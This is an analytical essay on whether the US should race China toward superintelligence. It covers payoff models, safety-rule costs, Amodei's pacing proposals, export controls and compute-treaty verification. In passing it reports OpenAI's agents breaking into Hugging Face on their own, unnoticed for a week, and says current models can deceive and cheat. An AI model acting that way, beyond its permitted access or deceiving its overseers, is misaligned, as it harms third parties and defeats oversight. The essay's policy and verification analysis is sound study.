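In a winner-takes-all contest between two evenly matched countries, winning safely can be valued at 1 and losing safely at 0. At the lower of the two plotted levels of technological uncertainty, the formulas imply that a joint pause is stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.6. Above about 8.9, each country should pause even if the other races. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then does less to improve a country's chances. The harm in the worked example is 4.5 on this scale, which makes the contest a trust dilemma at the lower uncertainty.

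The United States can do better by pausing even in Subversion, which seems to support the race argument because a reckless China might overtake a careful United States. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both countries made the same choice. By the formulas, Subversion then occurs when the harm from a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6. In that range, the leader does better by pausing while its rival races, because it still has a good chance of winning safely and racing too would add to the danger.

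That result depends on the model's assumption that a country that pauses can still build superintelligence first. In the model, a pausing country beats an evenly matched racer about 18 percent of the time. A country that really stopped would have no chance of building it first, so the model's pause is closer to a slow and careful programme than to the moratorium that Roussel and colleagues have in mind.

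Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go furthest, arguing that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. They lower the value of mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and of racing alone to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers, racing is as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a government unsure about its rival would still race.

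Their better argument is that a country's choice affects what its rival does. In the worked example's prisoner's dilemma, the risks were 5 and 10 percent. If China had an 80 percent chance of holding back when the United States did, but only a 20 percent chance when the United States raced, American restraint would be worth −0.5 on average and racing −7.1. Restraint is better as long as it raises the chance of Chinese restraint from 20 percent to at least 43 percent. The argument only works if China can see what the United States is doing and respond to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, but they think no rival is certain to do so.

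### Companies, disagreement and disbelief

Most of these models treat a country as a single player. In the United States, several companies decide how fast to develop AI, and their leaders' payoffs may differ from the country's. If a company's leaders valued winning at 30 instead of 10, they would race alone at any risk below 21 percent. They could value winning for personal as well as financial reasons. A commenter on the LessWrong post wrote that, for an individual leader, building superintelligence quickly could mean living almost forever instead of dying of old age.

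Having more companies also makes it more likely that one will misjudge the danger. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", because the least cautious developer can decide the outcome for everyone. If each of five developers has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that its system is safe, and their errors are independent, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will go ahead. A government can address this at home by giving all its companies the same rules, but no government can do that for both the United States and China.

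The models also usually assume that both sides agree about the risks. If they disagree, one optimistic government can start a race that the other would have avoided. Suppose Washington puts the risks at 5 and 10 percent, while Beijing puts them at 10 and 15. Beijing would hold back if Washington did. But Washington wants to race either way, and once Beijing expects that, it should race too.

A leader who doesn't believe in the danger sets both risks to zero. Joint restraint is then worth 3, racing alone 10, mutual racing 0 and holding back alone −10, so the leader sees a prisoner's dilemma whatever the real risks are. Trump has called loss of control a hoax, which puts him close to this position. Rendall and colleagues think many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence.

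Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously. They cite expert statements, opinion polls, several governments' AI safety institutes, and Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. Public concern and expert warnings may still have grown, but the game depends on what decision-makers believe.

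## Whether caution costs the lead

In most of these models, a country that holds back gives up some of its chance of winning. How much it gives up depends on what it does. People who argue about "slowing down" often lump together three measures with very different costs:

- rules that make companies test their models and report the results
- a delay before a company releases a new model or uses it in its own research
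- a limit on how fast capabilities grow

Premise 4, that caution or regulation costs the lead, is weakest for testing and reporting rules.

### What safety rules cost

In a 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated how much safety regulation would add to AI companies' costs. He looked at laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to publish their safety policies, not retaliate against whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if the models could. Alexander guessed that such tests would cost a big company $25 million, or 0.1 percent of the cost of training a GPT-6-generation model, which he put at $25 billion at least. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity,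 staffing and delay, and suggested 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for what campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, which brought the total to 2 percent.

By his count, the United States had ten times as much compute as China. If training cost 2 percent more, an American company could build a model 9.8 times as big as China's best, instead of ten times as big.

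Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. If a lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, then raising costs by a fraction *x* shortens it by

T × log₁₀(1 + x),

where *T* is the lead that a tenfold advantage brings. For a 2 percent increase, this comes to between three and six days. Chip sales matter far more. Alexander cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that selling China advanced chips could cut the American advantage to about twofold. By the same formula, a fall from tenfold to twofold would cost eight to 17 months. He complains that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including David Sacks, were also working to loosen the chip controls.

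The estimate is rough, and Alexander considers the possibility that it is ten times too low. A 10 percent increase would then shorten the lead by two to four weeks. He accepts that ten rules of that size could change the outcome of a close race. By the formula, they would shorten the lead by five to ten months, about all of the present lead.

A better objection is that the estimate treats delay as a monetary cost, but extra chips can't make up for lost time. If a test delays a model by a month, that takes up between a ninth and a quarter of a lead of four to nine months. As Alexander describes the rules, they require tests and reports but don't make anyone wait for the results. They would cause a substantial delay if a test found something alarming and the company acted on it, but tests are meant to make that response possible.

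Alexander thinks premise 4 is a stronger argument against a different kind of law, such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024. That act requires every institution that makes decisions with AI, including schools and small businesses, to assess each year whether the AI discriminates. Such a law could discourage people from using AI at all, and he thinks China hopes to win on adoption.

He also argues that safety rules might lengthen the American lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased model weights, and location tags on chips would make smuggling harder. Modest rules now might also prevent an accident that would lead to much harsher rules. The security argument seems the strongest, because theft of a model could wipe out the lead in models overnight. But requiring companies to report their security practices doesn't ensure that those practices are good.

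### Holding a model back

A company that delays a release loses sales, but its research needn't slow down, because its staff can go on using the model. The delay might also help preserve a lead, because Chinese developers can't distil a model they can't access. The newsletter essay *America First* suggests that if American companies slowed their releases together, open models elsewhere would probably slow down too. It calls this speculation, and nobody knows how much Chinese progress depends on American releases.

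A company that stops using its new model for research gives up more, since AI does a growing share of the work of building the next model. People can still make progress by older methods during either delay. A limit on capability growth would prevent that progress, so it is the measure most likely to use up a lead.

### Racing first and spending the lead later

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to race now and give up some of its lead for extra alignment work when AI starts to improve itself quickly. If the two countries were level, neither would dare to slow down. A good reason to save the time for late in the race is that safety researchers need advanced models to study.

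The plan depends on the leader in the race stopping at the right moment. AI improves gradually, so there may never be an obvious time to stop. The people in charge also have to believe in the danger, and Trump does not.

The national lead is also separate from any one company's lead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China, and its best company is one month ahead of the next. If the best company stops for three months, the country still leads, but the company falls behind its American competitor for the sake of safety that benefits everyone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position this way.

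In November 2026, a similar plan divided people who worry about AI. Alexander had written against "SURA", short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the idea that people at a company building dangerous AI should stop and say why. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause. But Alexander wanted to keep a fallback, "plan C", in which the more careful companies build very powerful AI as far ahead of the others as they can, work on its safety, and release it only when a less careful company is about to overtake them.

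Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that plan C is much more thoughtful in tone than the usual talk of American dominance but amounts to the same thing, because both require the good side to accelerate. He is right about the period before the stop, since the plans differ only if the stop comes. Until then, an outsider can't tell whether a company means to stop.

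### The letter and the September essay

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,100 people signed it, including Amodei and several companies' chief scientists and co-founders, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to deliberately pace AI development. Axios reported that one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Altman said that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

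Critics immediately accused the signatories of naivety about China and of regulatory capture, meaning that they wanted rules to suit themselves. They also asked why AI companies needed Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. The usual answer is that a company acting alone bears the whole loss. Amodei's company had said that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that was missing.

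Amodei developed the idea of pacing in his September essay. *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA* (Puel, 2026) reports that as recently as January he had thought it basically impossible to slow AI down, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed down. Besides the Hugging Face incident, he was worried that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the whole internet.

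Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known how to use the extra time. Studying the alignment of those models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn about alignment from them. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

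He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outsiders such as METR lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and training processes and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This needs the government's help, because the law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves.
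3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

According to Bauschard's summary, Amodei says that until the third step succeeds, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party.

### How much time a lead buys

Suppose Chinese developers keep advancing at the pace that American ones kept before they slowed down. The condition then allows the following:

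| American lead | A full stop uses it up in | Half speed uses it up in | Waits of 60 to 90 days it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 1 |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 2 or 3 |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 4 to 6 |

The last column assumes that all progress stops during a wait, so it overstates how much of the lead is lost. But in every row, the delay still can't exceed the lead. Working at half speed for twelve months delays the next dangerous capability by six months, the same as stopping for six. A lead of four to nine months therefore can't provide the year or two that Amodei hopes for, unless China slows down too or the lead grows.

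Even this uses up the entire lead, whereas Amodei wants the United States to stay ahead. If the country insisted on staying three months ahead, a three-month lead would allow no slowdown, and a six-month lead would allow only three months.

In the same essay, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Anthropic had earlier predicted that the United States would lead by 12 to 24 months if it closed such loopholes and stopped distillation, and that the two countries would be nearly level if it didn't, The Decoder reports. Export controls would provide the time that pacing uses up. They also make the proposal look like containment to Beijing, which won't help with the third step.

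Pacing would allow a longer delay if Chinese progress depended on American progress, as *America First* suggests it does. If American companies went at half speed and Chinese companies slowed to three-quarters, a lead of six months' progress would last two years and allow a year of delay.

The condition is hard to apply because estimates of the lead vary so widely. If officials think the lead is nine months and companies stop for six, but the true lead is four, the United States ends up two months behind. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, Chinese models could then do tasks about one and a half times as long as American ones could. That is far from domination, although the gap could widen if China's research then sped up first. If officials instead think the lead is four months when it is nine, they leave five months of possible safety work unused for fear of being overtaken.

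A gradual slowdown is safer than a stop when the lead is uncertain. Six months at half speed uses up only three months of the lead, so in the first example the United States would still be a month ahead and would have time to reassess what Chinese models could do.

Half speed may also be less drastic than it sounds. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, so halving it would restore roughly the old pace, which people did not consider slow at the time.

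### The November outline

On November 30, Amodei followed the essay with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a federal law. He again rejected stopping or pausing AI as infeasible and undesirable, and said the law should include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing.

The speed limit is the most specific proposal. AI companies have for years used AI for small jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model might build its own successor, which builds the next, with no human involved or even able to follow. Amodei wants to separate the two with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

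Anthropic adopted, as an experiment, a wait of only 14 days for itself. At METR's doubling time, the tasks that models can do get about 9 percent longer in 14 days and roughly 46 to 77 percent longer in 60 to 90 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to competition and investors.

Anthropic's other measures were larger. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company delayed the start of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to work on alignment and on protecting the models' weights. It also held back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and was moving more than 100 people into safety and security work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because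 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay sets Anthropic back more than it does the United States, whose other companies carried on. The day before, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for its Gemini model's latest leap.

### Too much caution or too little

*Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026), published in *UnHerd*, makes the usual objection from advocates of racing. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Trump agreed, that Chinese state media called pacing a strategy to contain China, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. Trump and the Chinese media could each be partly right, since pacing would narrow the gap and tighter export controls would widen it. If companies kept to Amodei's condition and measured the lead correctly, China would get closer but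 wouldn't get ahead. The objection is much stronger if companies misjudge the lead.

The accusation of regulatory capture is harder to judge. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the calls for pacing may be sincere but argues that a slowdown would also help the leading companies strategically. Some details of the November outline count against the accusation. Companies that write rules for their own benefit usually want protection from lawsuits and from stricter state laws. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei opposes both. He wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and says that compliance shouldn't shield a company from liability.

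Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, thinks the industry can't be trusted to restrain itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did on November 19. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied in his newsletter that those supervisors have an effect because the government can punish the bank. METR can't punish Anthropic. The November outline partly addresses this objection by calling for a law, but Congress hasn't passed one.

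Mowshowitz supports much of the outline but objects to the strategy behind it. Amodei wants Anthropic to start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its good practices, and concedes that staying ahead also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic also induces others to race to superintelligence. He thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate, so spreading them doesn't justify speeding up that race, and he points out that a company could set an example from second place.

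The mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher about the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that an AI nobody can stop is six model generations away. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. He compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85, when the only sensible thing is to stop.

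Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months to the same six generations, which is about what Amodei says he needs and more than the present American lead. So if the waits stopped progress and China didn't slow down, the law he proposes could break the condition he set in September. People and older models would keep working during a wait, so the actual delay would be shorter, but nobody knows by how much.

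Häggström wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its competitors do. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes a conditional pause. One company would stop trying to make its models more capable, define for itself what that covered, and move the staff to alignment and products. If nobody followed, it would resume, having lost at most roughly the length of the pause. A company could therefore try this for a few weeks without putting the American lead at risk. Irving admits that the hard part would be judging from ambiguous evidence whether competitors were following.

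## Whether AI can be restricted by export rules and treaties, as weapons are

An American company that paused could watch whether its competitors followed. A country that limited its own AI would have to find out what China was doing, and according to premise 5 it can't take China's word for that. But governments have limited several kinds of weapon without trusting each other, by agreeing on who could have what and then checking for compliance.

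Controlling AI like a weapon can also mean restricting who has it, as governments do with guns, rather than directing what it does, as a gun's owner does by aiming. Governments might be able to restrict who has AI even if nobody could direct what it does. Health authorities, for example, can restrict who keeps plague bacteria, even though no army can steer a plague.

Export rules and treaties both restrict who can have a technology, but they have opposite effects on a race. Export rules keep the technology from other countries while the country that wrote them continues developing it, so they are a way to win. A treaty restricts its own signatories too, so it can slow everyone down.

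### What governments can count

Arms control has worked best on things that are large and hard to make. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each posted inspectors at the gate of a factory in the other's country. Nuclear inspectors track material by weight, and treat eight kilograms of plutonium as about enough for one bomb. Enrichment gives a rough dividing line between peaceful and military uranium, since most power stations use uranium enriched to 5 percent or less and bombs need about 90 percent.

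A treaty on AI would have to deal with chips, model weights and algorithms, which are very different from each other:

| | Can governments count it? | Can its owner hide it? | Can others copy it? | Does military use look different from civilian use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | Yes | Some of them | Only by building more | Mostly |
| Fissile material | Yes, by weight | In small amounts | Only by producing more | Partly, by enrichment |
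| Advanced chips | Yes, at the factory | A few easily, 100,000 hardly | Only with a chip factory | No |
| Model weights | No | Yes | Yes, in hours | No |
| Algorithms | No | Yes | Yes, by explaining them | No |

Chips are the part of AI most like missiles. Anthropic calls them the most important ingredient for developing AI, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones. A single chip fits in a suitcase, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands working together. If each draws 1.5 kilowatts including its cooling, 100,000 chips need 150 megawatts, and a data center that large is hard to hide from a satellite or an electricity company. A cluster of 1,000 is easier to hide because it needs only 1.5 megawatts, no more than an ordinary factory might use.

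Model weights are much harder to restrict. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and the owner might not notice because the original would still be there.

The United States has already tried to restrict the export of algorithms. In the early 1990s, it classed strong encryption software as a munition. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. His supporters later printed the source code as a book, which could legally leave the country, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to recover the code. By 2000, the government had relaxed most of the rules.

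### Export rules for models

The United States has mostly restricted exports of chips, but it has tried to restrict exports of models too. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration scrapped it that May, before companies had to comply.

The Trump administration took a more drastic step a year later, on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. An executive order in June had called for a "voluntary framework" for giving the government early access to new models, and had stated that it did not require licensing. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system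 in practice.

The withdrawal shows how quickly a government can take a model off the market if the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and customers never hold a copy. No government could do the same to DeepSeek's R1, because anyone may already have a copy. Withdrawing a model also doesn't stop its developer from building a better one.

On October 16, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict deploying certain models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through a website, app or programming interface. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse. According to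 ChinaTalk, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

The US and Chinese governments both now accept that some AI is too sensitive to export freely. This slightly strengthens the case for a treaty, since neither can object in principle to treating AI as a controlled good. But their controls limit what the other side gets, and neither government has restricted what its own developers may build.

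Export controls may even make a treaty harder to verify. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the American controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can govern AI by governing chips. A treaty would rest on the same idea, but the controls may push China into making its own chips, as David Sacks warned. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was "probably many years behind". Once China catches up, nobody outside the country will be able to count its chips at the factory without Beijing's consent.

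### How inspectors could check a limit

If the two countries agreed to cap the compute used to train any model, inspectors would first have to find the chips. They could record each advanced chip as it left the factory, much as the missile inspectors watched the factory gate, and governments could require owners to keep large numbers of chips only in registered data centres. Intelligence agencies would look for unregistered sites by checking satellite images, electricity use and purchases of cooling equipment.

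Inspectors enforcing a treaty would need to find out what AI chips were doing. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly at high speed, while a small group can run a finished model. A treaty could therefore limit the connections between groups of chips in ordinary data centres. If the treaty allowed a training run, the developer could log it, and inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts to check the results against the log.

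They wouldn't need to check every chip. If a share *f* of the registered chips secretly took part in a forbidden run, and inspectors examined the records of *k* chips chosen at random, they would find at least one of the cheats with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 1 percent of the chips were being used to break the rules, inspectors who sampled 300 would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one in a thousand were, they would need to sample about 3,000 for the same chance. This assumes that a chip's records are hard to forge, and sampling would not find chips that nobody registered.

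Each side would also worry that the other's inspectors were spies. A developer won't hand over its training data and code to a rival government. Engineers would have to build a device that both sides had examined, and that reported only whether a training run had complied with the treaty.

Much of this equipment still has to be developed. IFP, the think tank whose chip calculation Alexander used, wants CAISI to lead a consortium with industry to build prototypes, hardware testbeds and one fully verifiable data centre. It also wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor compute without anyone's permission. The same recommendations include extending the American lead. A government could follow all of this advice before deciding whether it wanted a treaty, and the monitoring would be useful even if talks failed.

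### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a full design for how the United States and China could regulate AI together, written as a year-by-year scenario. According to the summary in *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two countries in the scenario track 98.5 percent of chips through audited data centres called "whitesites", and each can see what the other is doing.

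Plan A allows AI to advance rapidly in the early 2030s. In the middle of the decade, the United States and China stop at models about as capable as human geniuses so that researchers can work on alignment, and then deploy millions of these models. The AI Futures Project allows one to two years to develop the verification technology, and assumes that nobody will be able to assemble untraceable compute for about ten years.

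If the world had 20 million advanced chips, the missing 1.5 percent would be 300,000, enough for a very large training run if one government held them all. But the tracked projects would together have about 66 times as much compute. By Alexander's rule of thumb that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years, a government cheating with all the missing chips would be roughly two to three and a half years behind.

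That margin is comfortable as long as the lawful projects keep moving, but it shrinks during the pause because the secret project continues while the others stop. By this rough estimate, a pause of more than two to three and a half years could let a secret project overtake the countries that kept the agreement. In practice, the missing chips would probably belong to many owners in many places, which would reduce this risk, but better algorithms would increase it.

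### Better algorithms

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halves about every eight months, as researchers find more efficient methods. The estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of about five to 14 months. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. The number needed to train it in the same time would then fall as follows:

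| Years from now | If the need halves every 8 months | If it halves every 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 12,500 | 50,000 |
| 5 | about 550 | about 17,700 |
| 10 | 3 | about 3,100 |

The trend may run into limits long before it reaches three chips. But at anything like the present pace, a fixed ceiling on compute would be of little use within a few years. Governments would have to keep lowering it. Each time they did, inspectors would have to look for smaller sites, and the treaty would cover more businesses that use their chips for ordinary purposes.

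A treaty might slow this trend. Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, many of which need a lot of compute, so a ceiling on compute would also slow progress in algorithms, which is why the second column is included. But AI agents now do much of this research. If the treaty let companies keep running their existing models, they could use them to look for ways around the ceiling.

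An objection posted with the announcement of *AI 2040* is that limits on giant clusters would give humanity more time but might not prevent extinction by themselves if AI researchers can still communicate. A treaty could restrict research too, but it would be much more intrusive because inspectors would have to look for ideas instead of buildings, and the encryption case suggests how badly such rules can fail. Limits on compute are better suited to gaining a few years for alignment research than to preventing superintelligence permanently.

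### Who would stay ahead

Even perfect inspections wouldn't settle how much AI each country may have. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that a common danger doesn't resolve disagreements about relative power. Somebody would still have to decide who keeps the lead, who sets the thresholds and who inspects sites with links to the military. Plan A makes the deal attractive to China by giving it access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. Friedman thinks these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. If a deal preserved a decisive American advantage instead, Beijing would see it as containment.

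The present imbalance in compute makes it difficult for the United States and China to agree on limits. *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026), by the former chief executive of the jobs site Indeed, cites an estimate that Chinese companies own only about 5 percent of the world's AI compute. The United States would keep its advantage if both countries froze their compute at today's level, but it would give up most of that advantage if both accepted the same ceiling.

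In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleships, which were easy to count, in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan resented its share and left the treaty at the end of 1936. Still, the treaty halted an expensive race in battleships for more than a decade, though the navies went on competing in cruisers, which it limited much less.

How much the United States would lose by accepting something like Plan A depends on premise 2. If a lead of several months brings world domination, giving it up is an enormous concession. But if Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still deter an attack, the United States would mostly be giving up commercial and cyber advantages, a much smaller sacrifice for reducing the risk of losing control of AI.

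Hyams offers the response to nuclear weapons as a model, saying that the United States answered the Soviet bomb by leading the greatest global collaboration in history. This account omits the American arms buildup. The US stockpile grew from under 200 warheads in 1949 to about 31,000 in 1967, and the United States built most of those weapons in the same years that it helped create the international inspection system. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did more to limit how many countries had the bomb than to restrain those that already had it.

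### The biological weapons precedent

The United States has given up a whole class of weapons partly because it couldn't control them. On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the country would renounce biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. He said that such weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Wind, for example, can carry germs back over an army's own troops. Nixon also renounced them because the United States could already deter attacks with nuclear weapons and didn't want to show poorer countries how to make a cheap substitute.

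Three years later, the United States, the Soviet Union and dozens of other countries signed a convention that banned biological weapons but provided for no inspectors. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them for an organisation called Biopreparat that claimed to make civilian medicines. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989.

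People who accept premise 5 can find considerable support in this history. American restraint didn't produce Soviet restraint, and a treaty without inspectors restrained only the countries that meant to keep it. Nixon's announcement was sincere, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues hadn't believed it and thought the Americans were just hiding their programme better. Chinese officials might well think the same of an American AI company that said it had stopped.

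Yet Nixon's decision looks right even with hindsight. The Soviet Union cheated for about two decades and gained no usable military advantage, and the people known to have died in the Sverdlovsk leak were its own citizens. When a weapon is hard enough to control, giving it up can be sensible even if a rival keeps it.

The comparison is weaker for superintelligence in two ways. First, the United States could ignore Soviet germ weapons because it had nuclear weapons, and a controllable superintelligence might give a country that cheated much more power than anthrax did. Second, the anthrax killed people downwind of one plant, whereas an AI that escaped from a Chinese laboratory could threaten Americans as well. Renouncing its own programme would remove one source of that danger, but the United States would still need inspectors to check that China had done the same, and the 1972 convention had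 none.

For now, AI development is easier to inspect than biological weapons production. The equipment that makes a vaccine can also make a biological weapon, and it fits in an ordinary building, while a frontier training run takes a huge data centre. This difference will shrink as better algorithms reduce the compute needed.

### China's record

The Soviet Union's behaviour is poor evidence of how China would behave, and China's own record of keeping agreements is mixed. China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when it came into force in 1997, and has since let international inspectors into its chemical plants. In September 2015, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, though the agreement had no inspectors. Chinese hacking of American companies fell for a while, but American officials later accused China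 of breaking the agreement.

This is a reason to reject the strongest form of premise 5, that no agreement with China could be worth anything. It is consistent with a weaker form, that the United States shouldn't rely on a promise it can't check. In a trust dilemma, good enough inspections could give each side the confidence to hold back, but nobody has yet tried the kind of inspections AI would need.

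### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Under Trump, the subject moved into the trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first dialogue on AI within those negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

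Xi visited Washington a few days later, from September 23 to 25. The White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It was not clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Xinhua confirmed both the dialogue and the channel (*China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

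The White House said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua kept calling it AI. A serious agreement would need more careful language, because limiting superintelligence is very different from limiting all AI.

A direct line between Washington and Beijing for reporting AI incidents could still be useful. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It limited no weapons, but it gave their leaders a quick way to explain themselves. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese computers on their own, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a call might keep Beijing from mistaking the break-in for a deliberate attack. But OpenAI took a week to notice what its agents were doing, and with a similar delay Washington might not know about the break-in in time to call.

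Trump and Xi had both rebuffed recent calls from American technology companies to slow down on AI, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). China's account of the talks focused on jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI, Stan reports in *‘Always under human control’* (2026). Sarah Kreps, who had argued in the RAND collection that speed might be safer, told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both sides wanted to avoid a catastrophe but had also said AI was valuable for global competition. "That makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together," she said.

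In a speech on November 10, Bessent said that as next steps he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development. Six days after the speech, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

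Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

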